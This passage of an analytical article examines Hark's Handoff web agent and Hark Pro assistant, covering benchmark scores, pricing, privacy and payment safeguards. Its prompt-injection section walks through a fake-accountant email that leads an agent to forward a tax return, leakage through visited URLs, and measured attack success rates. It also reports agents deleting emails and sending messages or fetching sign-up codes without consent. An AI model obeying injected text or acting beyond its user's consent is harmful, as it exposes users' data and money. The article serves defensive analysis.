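That wording is cautious. The case study mentions two runs that reviewers flagged. In one, the agent used a list of top buys for 2026 when the task asked for 2025. In the other, it did the work correctly, but the final chart was just below the visible part of the page, so the reviewers marked the task for another run. If Blink received second attempts, its 100% is not quite comparable with a score from single attempts. Blink is also missing from Careerflow's copy of the ranking. Despite these caveats, "top-ever score" is accurate only for the official table.

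Browser Use, another developer of web agents, has made a similar claim. Müller, its chief executive, describes the company's 97% as "the highest score ever". Browser Use graded the results with its own judge, so that score doesn't belong in the human ranking.

### Hark's own tests

Hark also compared Handoff with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, using its own harness and a model judge. It reported these scores:

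| Test | Handoff | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebTailBench v2 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 66.9 |
| Hark's internal test | 83.2 | 75.2 | 80.5 |

WebTailBench is Microsoft's collection of less common errands. Microsoft describes it as 609 tasks in 11 categories that other tests cover poorly or not at all. Many of the original tasks contained dates that expired in November 2025. According to Microsoft's *Fara-7B*, version 2 moved those dates forward in May 2026 and revised the rubrics, the lists of criteria a judge uses to grade each run.

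The test can produce two different scores. Process success gives credit for taking the right steps, while outcome success requires the correct final state. On version 1.5, Awadallah and colleagues report 79.6% process success for GPT-5.4 but only 57.4% outcome success. An agent can take every step correctly and still fail on outcome, for instance because a restaurant has no free tables. The choice of measure can change a comparison. Agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 scored about the same on process, at 69.5% and 69.2%, but the GPT-5 agent led by ten points on outcome. It is unclear whether Hark's 68.6 measures process or outcome, so it can't safely be compared with Microsoft's numbers.

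GPT-5.5 scored 3.7 points higher than Handoff, or about 22 more tasks completed if Hark ran all 609 tasks once. If the two sets of runs were independent, the margin of error on that difference is about five points either way. GPT-5.5 was probably better on these errands, but the difference could be due to chance. Handoff's 1.7-point lead over Claude is even weaker evidence of a real difference.

Hark chose the tasks in its internal test, presumably to resemble what it expects customers to request. That is a sensible way to develop a product, but the scores are poor evidence of how Handoff compares with its rivals. Hark can train Handoff on similar tasks and adjust it when the scores are low, while OpenAI and Anthropic have never seen the test. Microsoft's training on imitation websites showed how much this kind of familiarity can help.

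But a home advantage for Handoff doesn't fully explain the change in ranking. If it did, both rivals should have fallen back by similar amounts. Claude was 1.7 points behind Handoff on WebTailBench and only slightly further behind, at 2.7 points, on the internal test. GPT-5.5 went from 3.7 points ahead to 8 points behind, so something about the internal test suited it particularly badly.

The harness is a plausible cause, perhaps in combination with the type of task. The HAL leaderboard, on its page *Online Mind2Web*, shows how strongly one can affect a comparison between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model. In the SeeAct harness, GPT-5 scored 42.33% and beat Claude Sonnet 4 at its high setting by almost six points. In the Browser-Use harness, GPT-5 fell to 32.00% and lost to Claude by more than seven. (HAL also announced in October 2026 that double counting had inflated some of its listed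 costs by a factor of two. The roughly fivefold cost gap between its two Claude Sonnet 4 runs may therefore be much smaller.)

Hark designed its harness around Handoff, and GPT-5.5 might do better in one that OpenAI had tuned. GPT-5.5 might also stop more often to ask the user for permission, which a judge could count as a failure if nobody is there to answer. Someone would need to read the failed runs to find out.

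### How grading errors change a score

In July 2026, Dong, Ma and colleagues did this for five other tests. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, they audited 150 runs that the tests had marked as failures. Two language models labelled every run independently. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every one on which the models disagreed.

The audit found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the verdicts, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it. For example, one agent correctly listed five book recommendations and was marked as failing. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. One task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

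These errors can be as large as the differences between leading agents. Let $s$ be the reported success rate, $e$ the share of recorded failures that were really successes, $b$ the share of recorded failures that came from broken tasks, and $f$ the share of recorded successes that were really failures. The corrected rate is then about

$$s' = \frac{s(1-f) + (1-s)\,e}{1-(1-s)\,b}$$

Assuming for now that $f$ is zero, applying the audit's rates to WebTailBench raises Handoff's score from 68.6 to 73.0 and GPT-5.5's from 72.3 to 76.3. Each correction is larger than the gap between the two agents. GPT-5.5 stays ahead if the judge makes errors at the same rates for both. But if the judge wrongly rejected 16.6% of Handoff's recorded failures and 6.7% of GPT-5.5's, the two ends of the audit's interval for that error, the scores would be nearly tied at 74.9 and 75.1.

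This is only an illustration, because the audit covered neither WebTailBench nor Online-Mind2Web. The tests it examined use scripts to check results, while Hark used a model judge. The error rate also varied, from none in 24 runs on a test of business software to about a fifth on two web tests. Even the auditors found some cases hard to decide. Among the 104 runs that both groups of people reviewed, the share that each annotator considered wrongly graded ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

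For a score near 100%, mistaken passes matter much more than mistaken failures. Handoff has only seven failures on Online-Mind2Web, and correcting a tenth of them would add less than one task. If 2% of its 293 passes were wrong, it would lose about six tasks and drop to 95.7%. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit doesn't measure how common mistaken passes are. The best protection against mistaken passes is careful human review, like the review that found the wrong year in Blink's shopping list.

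The audit also identified why the agents failed in the 122 runs that were correctly judged failures, which developers can't learn from a success rate alone. Misplaced clicks and other execution errors caused only 13.9% of these failures, while poor planning caused 35.2%. The most common single fault, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked a button labelled "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show no results.

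### Is Handoff the best web-browsing agent?

In August 2026, Handoff was among the best agents at fairly short tasks on public websites, and it led the official human-graded ranking by one task. Hark's headline claim is broader than this evidence supports. The score is still strong evidence of ability because outside reviewers confirmed it. Handoff also did far better than the agents of 2025, and its lead over ACT-2 is probably real. These results are impressive for a company's first product, especially at Handoff's token price.

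These scores are not enough to support the "world's best" headline. Navigator n1.5 is statistically tied with Handoff, and Blink reports a higher score. GPT-5.5 beat Handoff in a test that Hark itself ran. Hark deserves some credit for publishing that result, but it is hard to reconcile with the headline. As VentureBeat reported, Hark's comparison also left out GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which were newer than the models it included.

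Online-Mind2Web may no longer show which agent is best. The top agents fail eight tasks or fewer, so even a perfect successor to Navigator could complete only eight more. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes other public browser tests as also close to saturation, the point at which the leading models score too near the maximum for a test to separate them.

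The sample tasks from Online-Mind2Web also end when the agent has found or opened something. The errands that Hark advertises, such as booking flights, usually require an account, and some spend the user's money. A high score on public pages doesn't guarantee success on these errands, as the older Fara model's poor results on Microsoft's imitation services showed. Longer work is harder still, and *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) found that no agent could complete an entire everyday project without help.

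## October 2026: the launch of Hark Pro

Hark Pro became available on Tuesday, 6 October 2026, on the web and as an app for iOS and Android. In August people had to join a waiting list to try Handoff, but now anyone could use it for free and pay for more usage. (何 (2026), in *Hark Pro 亮相主打隱私保護 AI 助理可直接操作電腦*, dates the launch to a Wednesday, which is also correct, because it was already past midnight in Taipei when the news came out.)

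Hark Pro is a website and phone app that runs on other companies' operating systems, though Hark calls it an "operating system for your life". It is the kind of added app that Chowdhury argued against in March. Hark still plans to make its own device, but had nothing to show at the launch. For now, Hark Pro has to learn about its users mainly from what they type and the accounts they connect.

### The parts of the product

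The home screen centres on a text box that Hark calls the composer, where the user types requests as in other chatbots. The background is a picture meant to be calming and to reflect the user's taste. Chowdhury's showed clouds, and someone else's might show a sunset.

The left side shows a stack of proactive cards, each suggesting something to do. They appear once the user has connected an email account and other services. Wong's examples include giving a colleague an approval, authorising a delivery, checking in for a flight and sending receipts to Ramp, a service that handles business expenses.

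To produce a useful card for the flight, the system has to recognise the booking confirmation, find the departure time and wait until check-in opens. It also has to ignore nearly everything else in the inbox. Suppose 100 messages arrive in a day and three of them need action. A system that catches 95% of those three and wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce, on average, about 2.9 useful cards and 4.9 useless ones a day. For nine cards in ten to be useful, it could wrongly flag only about one in 300 of the others. Online-Mind2Web doesn't measure this ability, since every task in it starts with an instruction.

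The panels, also on the left, are widgets that display information without proposing an action. Hark Pro chooses their content from its memory, which records what the user does, likes and dislikes over time. Vargas (2026), in *Hark’s free AI assistant arrives on Mac to tackle the errands*, mentions regional restrictions on this memory. Where they apply, Hark Pro presumably has less to base its panels on.

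Handoff does the work that requires a website. It runs in the background, and 何 reports that a small window shows users what it is doing. The example tasks in that report are mostly office work and paperwork: answering email, approving expenses, planning business trips and renewing a vehicle registration. The window could help a user catch a mistake early. But someone who watches it for the whole task saves no time, so users will probably just glance at it occasionally, or watch it for the first few tasks while they decide how far to trust the agent.

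### A graphical interface for AI

Chowdhury's main argument for this design is that today's chatbots resemble command lines, the text-only screens people once used to operate computers. He told Wong that Hark's aim was almost "to build a graphical user interface to this future technology", and compared that aim to what the original Macintosh did for desktop computers.

On a command line, the user has to know the commands and type them exactly. The Macintosh showed files and menus on the screen, so people could see what was possible and point to what they wanted. A chatbot avoids the command line's worst fault by accepting ordinary language and tolerating spelling mistakes, but its empty text box still gives little indication of what the system can do. Someone who doesn't know that an agent can file expenses will never ask it to. A card that offers to upload a receipt solves this problem much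 as a menu would.

Cards are less predictable than menus, though. People learn where to find a menu's commands because they stay in the same place, while the cards change with the contents of the inbox. If the system misses something, no card appears, and the user has to go back to the text box and know what to ask for.

Wong was not convinced that the result was new. After what he called a very brief demonstration, he described Hark Pro as still mostly a prompt box. He had seen similar suggestions from Google's Gemini, Siri AI, Samsung's Galaxy AI and Poppy, an app that no longer exists. But he thought the presentation felt more like an operating system, and that the stacked cards and layered notifications looked almost like Apple's work.

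His doubt about the features seems right, but the design could still be good. Xerox built computers with windows and a mouse years before the Macintosh, and Apple's contribution was largely to make the idea affordable and easy to use. Hark could succeed in the same way with features that others already have. The evidence would be people regularly acting on the cards, which a demonstration by the company's own head of design can't show.

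The graphical-interface argument also conflicts somewhat with Handoff. The websites that Handoff clicks through are already graphical interfaces, and Chowdhury's case for an agent is that many of them are tedious to use. Hark is proposing to put one interface in front of many others. 何 similarly describes the strategy as an assistant layer that would replace moving between separate apps. If this works, most of the benefit will come from the agent behind the interface, and a plain text box in front of an equally good agent would provide much of it.

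### The DoorDash demonstration

For the demonstration, Chowdhury used Hark Pro during a video call with Wong:

1. He asked for a Filet-O-Fish, McDonald's fish sandwich, to be delivered through DoorDash.
2. Hark Pro started a cloud computer.
3. Handoff clicked through the DoorDash website and checked the payment details.
4. After several minutes it stopped, and Chowdhury only had to confirm the payment.

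Wong objected that he could have opened the DoorDash app and finished sooner. Chowdhury replied that an agent lets people choose what to do with their time. He said he had been talking to Wong and concentrating on the demonstration while Handoff was ordering the food.

They were measuring different things. Wong was counting the minutes until the order was ready, and Chowdhury was counting the minutes that the user had to spend on it. Let $h$ be the attention a task takes by hand, $r$ the attention needed to write the request, $c$ the attention needed to check the result, and $s$ the probability that the agent succeeds. If the user notices every failure and then does the task by hand, the agent takes up $r + c + (1-s)h$ minutes of attention on average. It therefore saves attention when

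$$r + c < s\,h$$

The total running time doesn't appear in this formula, which supports Chowdhury's reply. But the agent saves little time on a sandwich order. If ordering by hand takes three minutes, and writing the request and checking the order take a total of one minute, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time saves less than two minutes. An interruption when the agent asks for confirmation could easily use that up. The running time also matters if the user is hungry.

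Chowdhury's better example was finding a dentist who takes the user's insurance and has an appointment before work. He said he didn't want to look through ten bad websites to find one.

Suppose each of the ten sites takes four minutes to read, so the search takes 40 minutes by hand, and making the request and checking the result take six minutes. An agent that succeeds only 70% of the time would still save 22 minutes on average. An agent that is too unreliable for a short task can therefore be worth using for a long, dull one.

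But the formula assumes that the user notices failures, which is harder when the agent searches for a dentist. The user can check a sandwich order's item, address and price on one page before paying, but a shortlist of dentists doesn't show which practices the agent wrongly left out. If the agent misreads an insurance page and drops the best practice in town, the user will probably never find out. A list of every practice it looked at, with the reason for each rejection, would take a few more minutes to read but would make the search much easier to check.

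The demonstration shows only that Handoff could complete one order, on a site that Hark had already used as an example in August, with a Hark executive choosing the task. Chowdhury described the dentist search but didn't run it.

### The cinema and the car park

Hark also says its assistant can anticipate what a user will need next. A press release that Wong quotes gives the example of a trip to the cinema. Hark Pro buys the ticket and finds good seats. It then looks into parking, offers to reserve a space in the nearest garage and sends the QR code for getting in. According to Hark, these messages arrive one at a time, each when the user needs it.

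Wong called this ambitious. He couldn't confirm that Hark Pro can do it, but gave the company the benefit of the doubt until he had connected his own account.

Handoff already does tasks similar to each of these steps. Joining them is harder because the usual loop ends once a task is finished. Here the system has to keep track of the plan after the ticket purchase, start working again without a new request, and deliver the QR code hours or days later. It also has to determine or infer that the user is coming by car, since someone who always takes the bus would find the offer of a parking space irritating.

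Both bookings have to succeed as well. If the ticket and the parking space each had the 97.67% success rate that Handoff achieved on Online-Mind2Web, and the failures were independent, both would succeed about 95% of the time. At Handoff's 68.6% on WebTailBench, both would succeed only 47% of the time. The rate for a large cinema chain and a well-known parking service is probably closer to 95%, since such sites are popular and fairly standard. Neither test measures whether the messages would come at the right time.

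Hark says that Hark Pro *offers* to reserve the parking space, which limits the damage from a wrong guess because the user can decline. An agent that paid for parking whenever it thought the user might need it would be much riskier.

### Where the work happens

何 writes that Hark Pro carries out tasks directly on the user's computer, and that its design emphasises on-device computation to protect privacy. This conflicts with the other reports. Wong watched Hark Pro start a cloud computer for the DoorDash order, and Vargas also writes that the assistant works through one. According to Hark's August press release, Handoff's browser runs on a dedicated virtual computer.

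The cloud account is almost certainly right. It comes from Hark itself and fits how the company released the product. Hark Pro launched with a website and phone apps, but no Mac or Windows program. A website in a browser tab can't move the mouse in other windows, and an iPhone app can't freely operate other apps, so Hark Pro had no obvious way to take over a user's own computer on 6 October.

The small activity window may explain the mistake, because it shows a browser at work on the user's screen although the browser is running on a remote machine. The user's phone or laptop does some of the work, such as displaying the cards and sending the request. But the agent opens web pages on the remote machine, so 何's report gives no good reason to think that a user's data stays on the device.

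#### The 36 browsers

A Spanish news site, citing The Next Web, reported that Hark Pro supports 36 browsers. The wording suggests that it works in 36 different browsers, such as Chrome and Safari, which would be an odd thing to advertise because few people use anything beyond a handful of well-known ones. Handoff also brings its own browser.

The figure of 36 makes more sense as a limit on how many browsers Hark Pro can run at once. This would fit the dentist search, in which several browsers worked in parallel. But Wong doesn't say how many browsers the search used, so both the figure and this interpretation remain unconfirmed.

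If the interpretation is correct, the feature could save a lot of time on searches. At four minutes per site, checking 36 dental practices in one browser would take two hours and 24 minutes. With 36 browsers, the search could take little more than four minutes, plus the time to compare the results. The feature would save little time on an order from a single shop, because the agent has to choose the food before it can pay for it.

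Running the browsers in parallel doesn't reduce the amount of work. If each site takes 15 steps, and each step costs as much as in the 50-step errand priced earlier, the whole search would cost about $1.50 in tokens, nearly eleven times as much as that errand. A user could start it with one sentence. Someone on a plan with limited usage might use much of a month's allowance this way without noticing.

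### Prices and the free offer

The free plan includes a limited amount of usage. Wong reports that $20 a month buys twice as much and $100 a month buys ten times as much, so both paid plans cost $10 per multiple of the free allowance. Compared with staying on the free plan, however, the $100 plan is better value. It adds nine allowances for about $11 each, while the $20 plan adds one for $20.

The value of either plan depends on the size of the free allowance, which can't be worked out from the multiples. Handoff's reported token prices give a rough idea of what Hark could afford to include. A 50-step errand would cost about $0.14 in tokens, so $20 would cover roughly 140 errands and $100 about 700, or 23 a day. The real allowances are probably smaller, because Hark also has to pay for the virtual computers, for reading connected email to produce the cards, and for users on the free plan.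 If the free plan included 30 such errands a month, the tokens would cost about $4.20 per user at those prices, compared with $8.40 on the $20 plan and $42 on the $100 plan.

Hark's monthly prices of $20 and $100 matched those of its most obvious new competitor, Muse, a personal agent that Meta had released in the United States four weeks earlier. IT168's *Meta推出个人AI代理Muse* (2026) lists a free Muse plan and two paid ones with higher limits on the tasks the agent will carry out. Muse has a panel that shows how much of the allowance is left, and it warns users before the free usage runs out. With identical prices, a customer would have to compare how much work each plan covers and how often the agent gets it right. Handoff's low token price would help Hark compete with Muse only if the company passed the savings on as larger allowances.

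Hark reportedly also offered its paid plan free to the first 100,000 people who signed up. It is unclear which of the two plans the offer covered, how long the plan would stay free, and whether all the places were filled.

The value of the offer depends heavily on which plan it covered. If every place was taken, subscriptions to the $20 plan would be worth $2 million a month at list price, or $24 million over a full year, which is a little over 3% of the $700 million that Hark raised in May. Subscriptions to the $100 plan would be worth $10 million a month, or $120 million a year, about a sixth of the money raised. The cheaper plan is therefore more likely, unless the offer lasted only a month or two.

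Either way, the list price probably overstates what Hark would spend. Many people who sign up for a free subscription hardly use it, and some of the others would never have paid. If the 100,000 users averaged 20 errands a month at $0.14 each, the tokens would cost $280,000 a month. In return, Hark would see how its agent performs on a far wider range of websites and requests than the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web cover.

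## From October 2026: accounts, payments and personal data

Most of the errands Hark advertises require access to the user's accounts. Handoff can compare airfares on public pages, but it can't file a receipt with Ramp, message a candidate on LinkedIn or send dinner to a saved address unless it is logged in as the user. The proactive cards also depend on connected accounts, so a user who connects none gets little more than a chatbot that can browse the web.

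### What the user hands over

When a person logs in to a shop, the shop's server gives the browser a session cookie, a long random string that the browser sends with every later request. Until the cookie expires, the shop treats whoever holds it as the customer. With Handoff, the browser runs on Hark's cloud computer, so the cookie is there too. The agent can then do nearly everything the user could do on the site, including reading old orders, changing the delivery address and buying things with a stored card, and few shops offer a view-only login that would prevent this.

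Access to email is even more powerful, because other services use email to verify a user's identity. An agent that can read all of a user's messages could request a password reset at a shop, open the link and get into an account the user never connected to it. Many sites also send one-time codes by email. TechCrunch's *Instinct’s powerful AI assistant is raising privacy and security concerns* (2026) reports that testers of Instinct, a rival personal agent, saw it fetch sign-up codes by itself to complete tasks. This is convenient, but alarming if the user didn't want the new account.

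How much access an agent gets depends on how the user connects the account. If the agent connects to Gmail through Google's API, it can request permission only to read messages, and Google shows the user which permissions the agent has requested. If the user logs in to Gmail in the cloud browser, the agent gets access to the whole mailbox and can also send messages. It is unclear which method Hark Pro uses for which accounts. Vargas names account permissions as one of two things about Hark Pro that deserve a closer look.

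Hark Pro's memory combines information from the user's accounts, which can reveal things that no single account does. For example, a pharmacy order, a calendar entry at a clinic and a cancelled gym membership may together reveal an illness. The inbox also holds messages from people who have no agreement with Hark.

Some users avoid giving one company all this by running an agent themselves. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes an IT consultant in Bengaluru who uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to read his Gmail and summarise the previous day's important messages. The stored data can then stay on the user's machine, although the agent still sends the text to an outside company if it uses a hosted model. But self-hosting leaves the user responsible for security, and Consumer Reports' *AI News & Marketplace Roundup* notes that OpenClaw has raised concerns about giving an agent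 full access to someone's digital life.

### What Hark promises about the data

Hark says it will never sell users' data or share it with advertisers, and that users can delete their data at any time, according to Wong. The first two promises are believable for a company that sells subscriptions, and they rule out the most familiar way of making money from a free service. They do not cover what Hark itself does with the data, how long Hark keeps it, or which staff and contractors can see it.

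A company can keep a promise not to sell users' data and still train AI models on it, because the data stays with the company. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), last revised on 26 August, also states that its maker, Spear Street Technology, does not sell users' information, but it allows the company to use some of that information to develop and improve its services. Two days before that revision, TechCrunch had reported that Instinct's terms of service gave the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to train AI models on users' material.

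Hark's promises, as Wong relays them, don't rule out training on user data. Hark trains Handoff partly by imitation, so users' real errands would make good demonstrations, though this doesn't show that Hark trains on them. Anyone about to connect an inbox should check Hark's terms for an explicit statement about training and a way to opt out, because a promise not to sell data doesn't cover training.

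Deleting a user's data also takes more than disconnecting an account. To answer questions about an inbox quickly, an assistant usually copies the messages into an index, a searchable store of its own. Disconnecting the account stops new messages from arriving but doesn't empty the index. Instinct's testers at first couldn't delete indexed Gmail data, and the agent kept summarising their inboxes after they had disconnected them. A full deletion would have to remove the copied messages and the facts in the agent's memory that came from them. If a company has already trained a model on the data, reliably removing the data's influence means retraining the model without it, which hardly any company would do for one user.

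A user who leaves Hark Pro should therefore delete the data in Hark's settings and withdraw the app's permission in the email account. For accounts the agent entered through its browser, the user should log out of all devices, which normally makes the old cookies useless.

Vargas also singles out Hark's restriction of memory in some regions. European data-protection law is a likely reason, since it gives people rights over profiles of themselves and sets stricter conditions for sensitive information such as health data. OpenAI likewise left out the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland when it first expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025. Such a restriction would at least reduce the privacy risk for European users.

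### Keeping passwords away from the model

An agent can log in without its model ever handling the password. In July 2026, the password manager 1Password introduced a system that does this for Anthropic's Claude (Constantin, 2026, *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*). It followed in October with 1Password for Agents, which does the same for AI agents more generally (Hale, 2026, *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you*).

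The general idea is to split the login between the model and separate software that holds the password. When the model reaches the login page, it requests access. The other software fills in the password and submits the form, and the model continues from the page that appears after login. Because the password never enters the model's input, it can't appear in a log of the conversation, and a malicious page can't get the model to reveal it. Password managers also compare the site's address with the saved one before filling anything in, so they don't enter the password on a fake login page that a model looking at a screenshot might mistake for the real one.

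OpenAI used a simpler method in Operator. The user took over the remote browser to type the password, and OpenAI said it took no screenshots during that time. Hark's August press release doesn't explain how Handoff handles passwords.

Neither method limits what the agent does after it has logged in. Someone who wants a document from a user's mailbox doesn't need the password if an agent with an open session will send it.

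### Prompt injection

A language model receives the user's request, the harness's instructions and the contents of web pages as one sequence of text and images. Developers label these parts and train the model to obey only some of them, but the model has to apply that distinction itself and sometimes gets it wrong. In a prompt injection, somebody exploits this by placing text in a page or message that the agent treats as an instruction from its user.

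Suppose a user asks an agent each morning which emails need an answer. An attacker, who needs only the user's email address, sends a message that appears to come from an accountant. In it, the attacker tells the assistant handling the mailbox to forward the latest tax return to a certain address so that the filing can be completed on time. A person would probably find this odd and call the accountant. An agent that follows this instruction finds the tax return, emails it to the attacker and carries on with the summary. The user sees a normal list of emails to answer.

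This was possible because the agent could read private data, read text written by a stranger, and send something out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The attack required all three because the attacker needed something worth stealing, a way to give the agent the instruction, and a way to get the tax return out.

The last condition is hard to remove from a browser agent, because opening a web address transmits information even if the agent has no send button. An attacker could use text to tell the agent to visit a page whose address ends in the user's account number, then read the number in the page's visitor records. The agent could also leak the number by posting a review or filling in a contact form.

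Hark Pro meets all three conditions when a user has connected an email account and Handoff can act in it. The proactive cards also make the agent easier for an attacker to reach. With an ordinary browser agent, an attacker depends on the user sending it to a page that contains the attacker's text. Hark Pro has to go through incoming email to decide what deserves a card, so a stranger's text can reach a model without the user asking for anything.

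How dangerous this is depends on whether the model that reads the email can also start Handoff, which Hark hasn't specified in its press release. If the model can only write cards, an injected instruction can at worst produce a misleading card, such as one that proposes paying a false invoice, and the user still has to accept it. But people might well trust a card from their own assistant more than the email behind it, so each card should show its source. If the model can also start Handoff, the injected text could lead to an action much more directly.

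Running the browser in the cloud protects the user's laptop from malicious software on websites, which would infect Hark's virtual machine instead. The tax return is still at risk because the mailbox is available from the cloud computer too.

### Measured attack rates and defences

In August 2025, when Anthropic began a trial of Claude as a Chrome extension, it ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without special protection, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. New safeguards reduced the rate to 11.2%. By November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser, against an attacker that combined and adapted several known techniques.

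Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests, reports much higher attack success rates against agents that operate a whole computer through its screen. A single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. When the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, at least one succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

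Repeated attempts matter because email costs nothing to send. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works would be

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 17.8%, this reaches 86% after ten attempts and is practically 100% after 200. The measured 78.6% is lower, so the attempts were not independent. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail every time in others. The percentages would match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. If the test was that small, the benefit of the safeguards is quite uncertain.

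These figures don't transfer directly to Handoff, because Anthropic has since released newer models and the attackers in such tests are more skilled and persistent than most people who send malicious email. But even a low success rate per message can matter for a popular product. If a malicious email fools the agent one time in a thousand, a criminal who sends it to 100,000 users can expect about 100 successes.

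Hark does not appear to have published a test of this kind. In its August press release, it claims the top score on Online-Mind2Web and a low token price but doesn't report how often attacks on the agent succeed. The score is not evidence of resistance to attack, because nobody in that test tries to mislead the agent, and the tasks often require it to obey the text on a page. Outsiders therefore can't tell how easily Handoff can be fooled. For a product that asks for access to email, this is a more serious omission than Hark's failure to name the base model.

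Developers have two broad kinds of defence. One is to make the model better at recognising attacks, by training it on examples and adding classifiers, which are smaller models that scan incoming text for suspicious instructions. This keeps the agent flexible, but Anthropic's figures show that some attacks get through.

The other approach is to restrict what the agent can do even when an attack fools it. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, a research system from 2025, has one model write a plan from the user's request before it sees any outside text. A second model reads the emails and pages but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden transfers. In the example above, the plan would contain steps for reading and summarising, and the accountant's email could not add a step for forwarding. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks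 in the AgentDojo test, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

That is a modest drawback, but the method suits API calls better than clicking. An agent on an unfamiliar website can't plan all its clicks in advance, because what it should click next depends on the page. A browser agent could still use a coarser version, in which the harness lets it open only DoorDash when it orders dinner. A search through ten dentists' websites would need looser limits, but it wouldn't need access to the user's email.

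MK describes another common safeguard, a file that defines the agent's identity and lists what it must not do without asking. Such a file can improve ordinary behaviour, but it is weak protection against an attacker because it is also just text that the model has to follow. A rule in the harness that blocks outgoing email until the user presses a button works regardless of what the model has read.

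### How an agent can pay

An agent can pay most easily with a card that the shop already has on file. The agent only needs to press the order button, and it never sees the full card number. But the shop can usually charge the card up to its ordinary limit, so a mistake in the quantity can be expensive.

A virtual card limits how much money the user can lose to an error or an attack. The bank or card company issues a separate number that draws on the user's account, with a spending limit and sometimes a restriction to one merchant or one purchase. With a $40 card for dinner, the user can lose at most $40. However, the user has to guess the right limit. If it is too low, a delivery fee can make the order fail, and hotels and car-rental firms may hold a deposit well above the price. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced a related approach, in which an agent pays with a token that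 stands in for the card and carries the user's limits.

The agent can also prepare the purchase and leave the final step to the user, as Hark Pro did in the DoorDash demonstration. However, Hark's August press release advertised ordering dinner "end-to-end" and booking flights, which could mean that Handoff pays as well. Hark may have added the confirmation before launch, or it may have used "end-to-end" loosely. One order with one confirmation doesn't establish whether Hark Pro always asks for confirmation or whether users can turn that off.

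### What confirmation catches and what it misses

A confirmation before payment works well against mistakes the user can see on the final page, such as two sandwiches instead of one, an old address or an unexpected fee. It also stops an attacker from spending money unnoticed, if the user reads the page.

People read less carefully when the answer is nearly always yes. On Online-Mind2Web, Handoff completed about 42 tasks for each one it failed. If it did as well with orders, a user would approve some 42 correct ones before meeting a wrong one. Let $e$ be the share of orders with an error and $d$ the share of those errors that the user notices. The share of wrong orders that go through is then

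$$w = e(1-d)$$

If the agent's error rate $e$ is 2.33% and a careful user notices 80% of errors ($d$), about one order in 200 goes through wrong. If habit lowers $d$ to 30%, the share of wrong orders more than triples, to about one in 60, even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed.

Some errors don't show on the final page. A product's name can look right while the model number belongs to last year's version. The agent may have overlooked a cheaper flight, or accepted a free trial that renews at full price next month. If the agent also writes the summary that the user confirms, and it has misread the page, the summary will be wrong too. Showing the user the shop's own checkout page, or having the harness read the amount and the merchant from it, avoids this.

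Confirmation before payment also doesn't prevent harm from actions that cost no money. Instinct's testers reported that it sent emails without their explicit confirmation, according to TechCrunch, and an email can't be taken back once it has arrived. Cancelling a reservation, accepting a contract or giving a stranger the user's address can all do more harm than ordering the wrong sandwich. Microsoft's critical points for Fara1.5 are a better model, because they cover personal details and commitments as well as purchases. It is hard to decide which actions should require confirmation, since an agent that asked about everything would save its user very little time.

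Hark Pro could reasonably ask before it sends anything to a new recipient, and let the user approve routine replies in batches. It should also keep a record of its actions, so that mistakes are easier to reverse if the user notices them soon.

#### Who pays for a mistake

If an agent orders the wrong thing, the user will usually have to sort it out with the shop. Electronic-transactions laws in nearly every US state recognise contracts that an automated agent forms for the person using it, even if nobody reviewed the purchase. Instinct's terms authorise the agent to enter into binding agreements for its user. Banks must refund most unauthorised card payments, but it is hard to call a purchase unauthorised when the user gave the agent access to the account. The law is less settled when prompt injection causes the purchase, because the user authorised the agent but not the thief.

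Consumers in the EU can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The exceptions include fresh food, hotel rooms for fixed dates, passenger transport and tickets for dated events, which cover much of what Hark advertises. Under US rules, when customers book directly with an airline at least a week before departure, the airline must let them cancel free of charge within 24 hours or hold the fare for that long. A user who lets Handoff book a flight should therefore check the ticket the same day.

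### European payment rules

In the EU, the bank may also ask for confirmation. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments that a customer starts. The customer has to prove their identity with two of three things: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint.

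For an online payment, the approval must also belong to a specific amount and a specific payee. If either one changes, the approval no longer counts. An agent's purchase would typically go like this:

1. The agent presses the order button in its cloud browser, and the shop sends the payment request to the bank that issued the card.
2. The bank sends a notification to the user's phone with the shop's name and the amount.
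3. The user approves it with a fingerprint in the banking app.
4. The bank tells the shop, and the page in the cloud browser moves on to the order confirmation.

The agent can't complete the third step, because it requires the user's phone and fingerprint. A purchase therefore can't run entirely in the background. If the user is in a meeting and doesn't respond, the request times out and the agent has to try again. However, the step gives the user a check that doesn't depend on what the agent says it is buying. Even an agent under an attacker's control can't make the bank display the wrong amount, but the notification doesn't list the items, so the user can't use it to catch a mistake such as the wrong shoe size.

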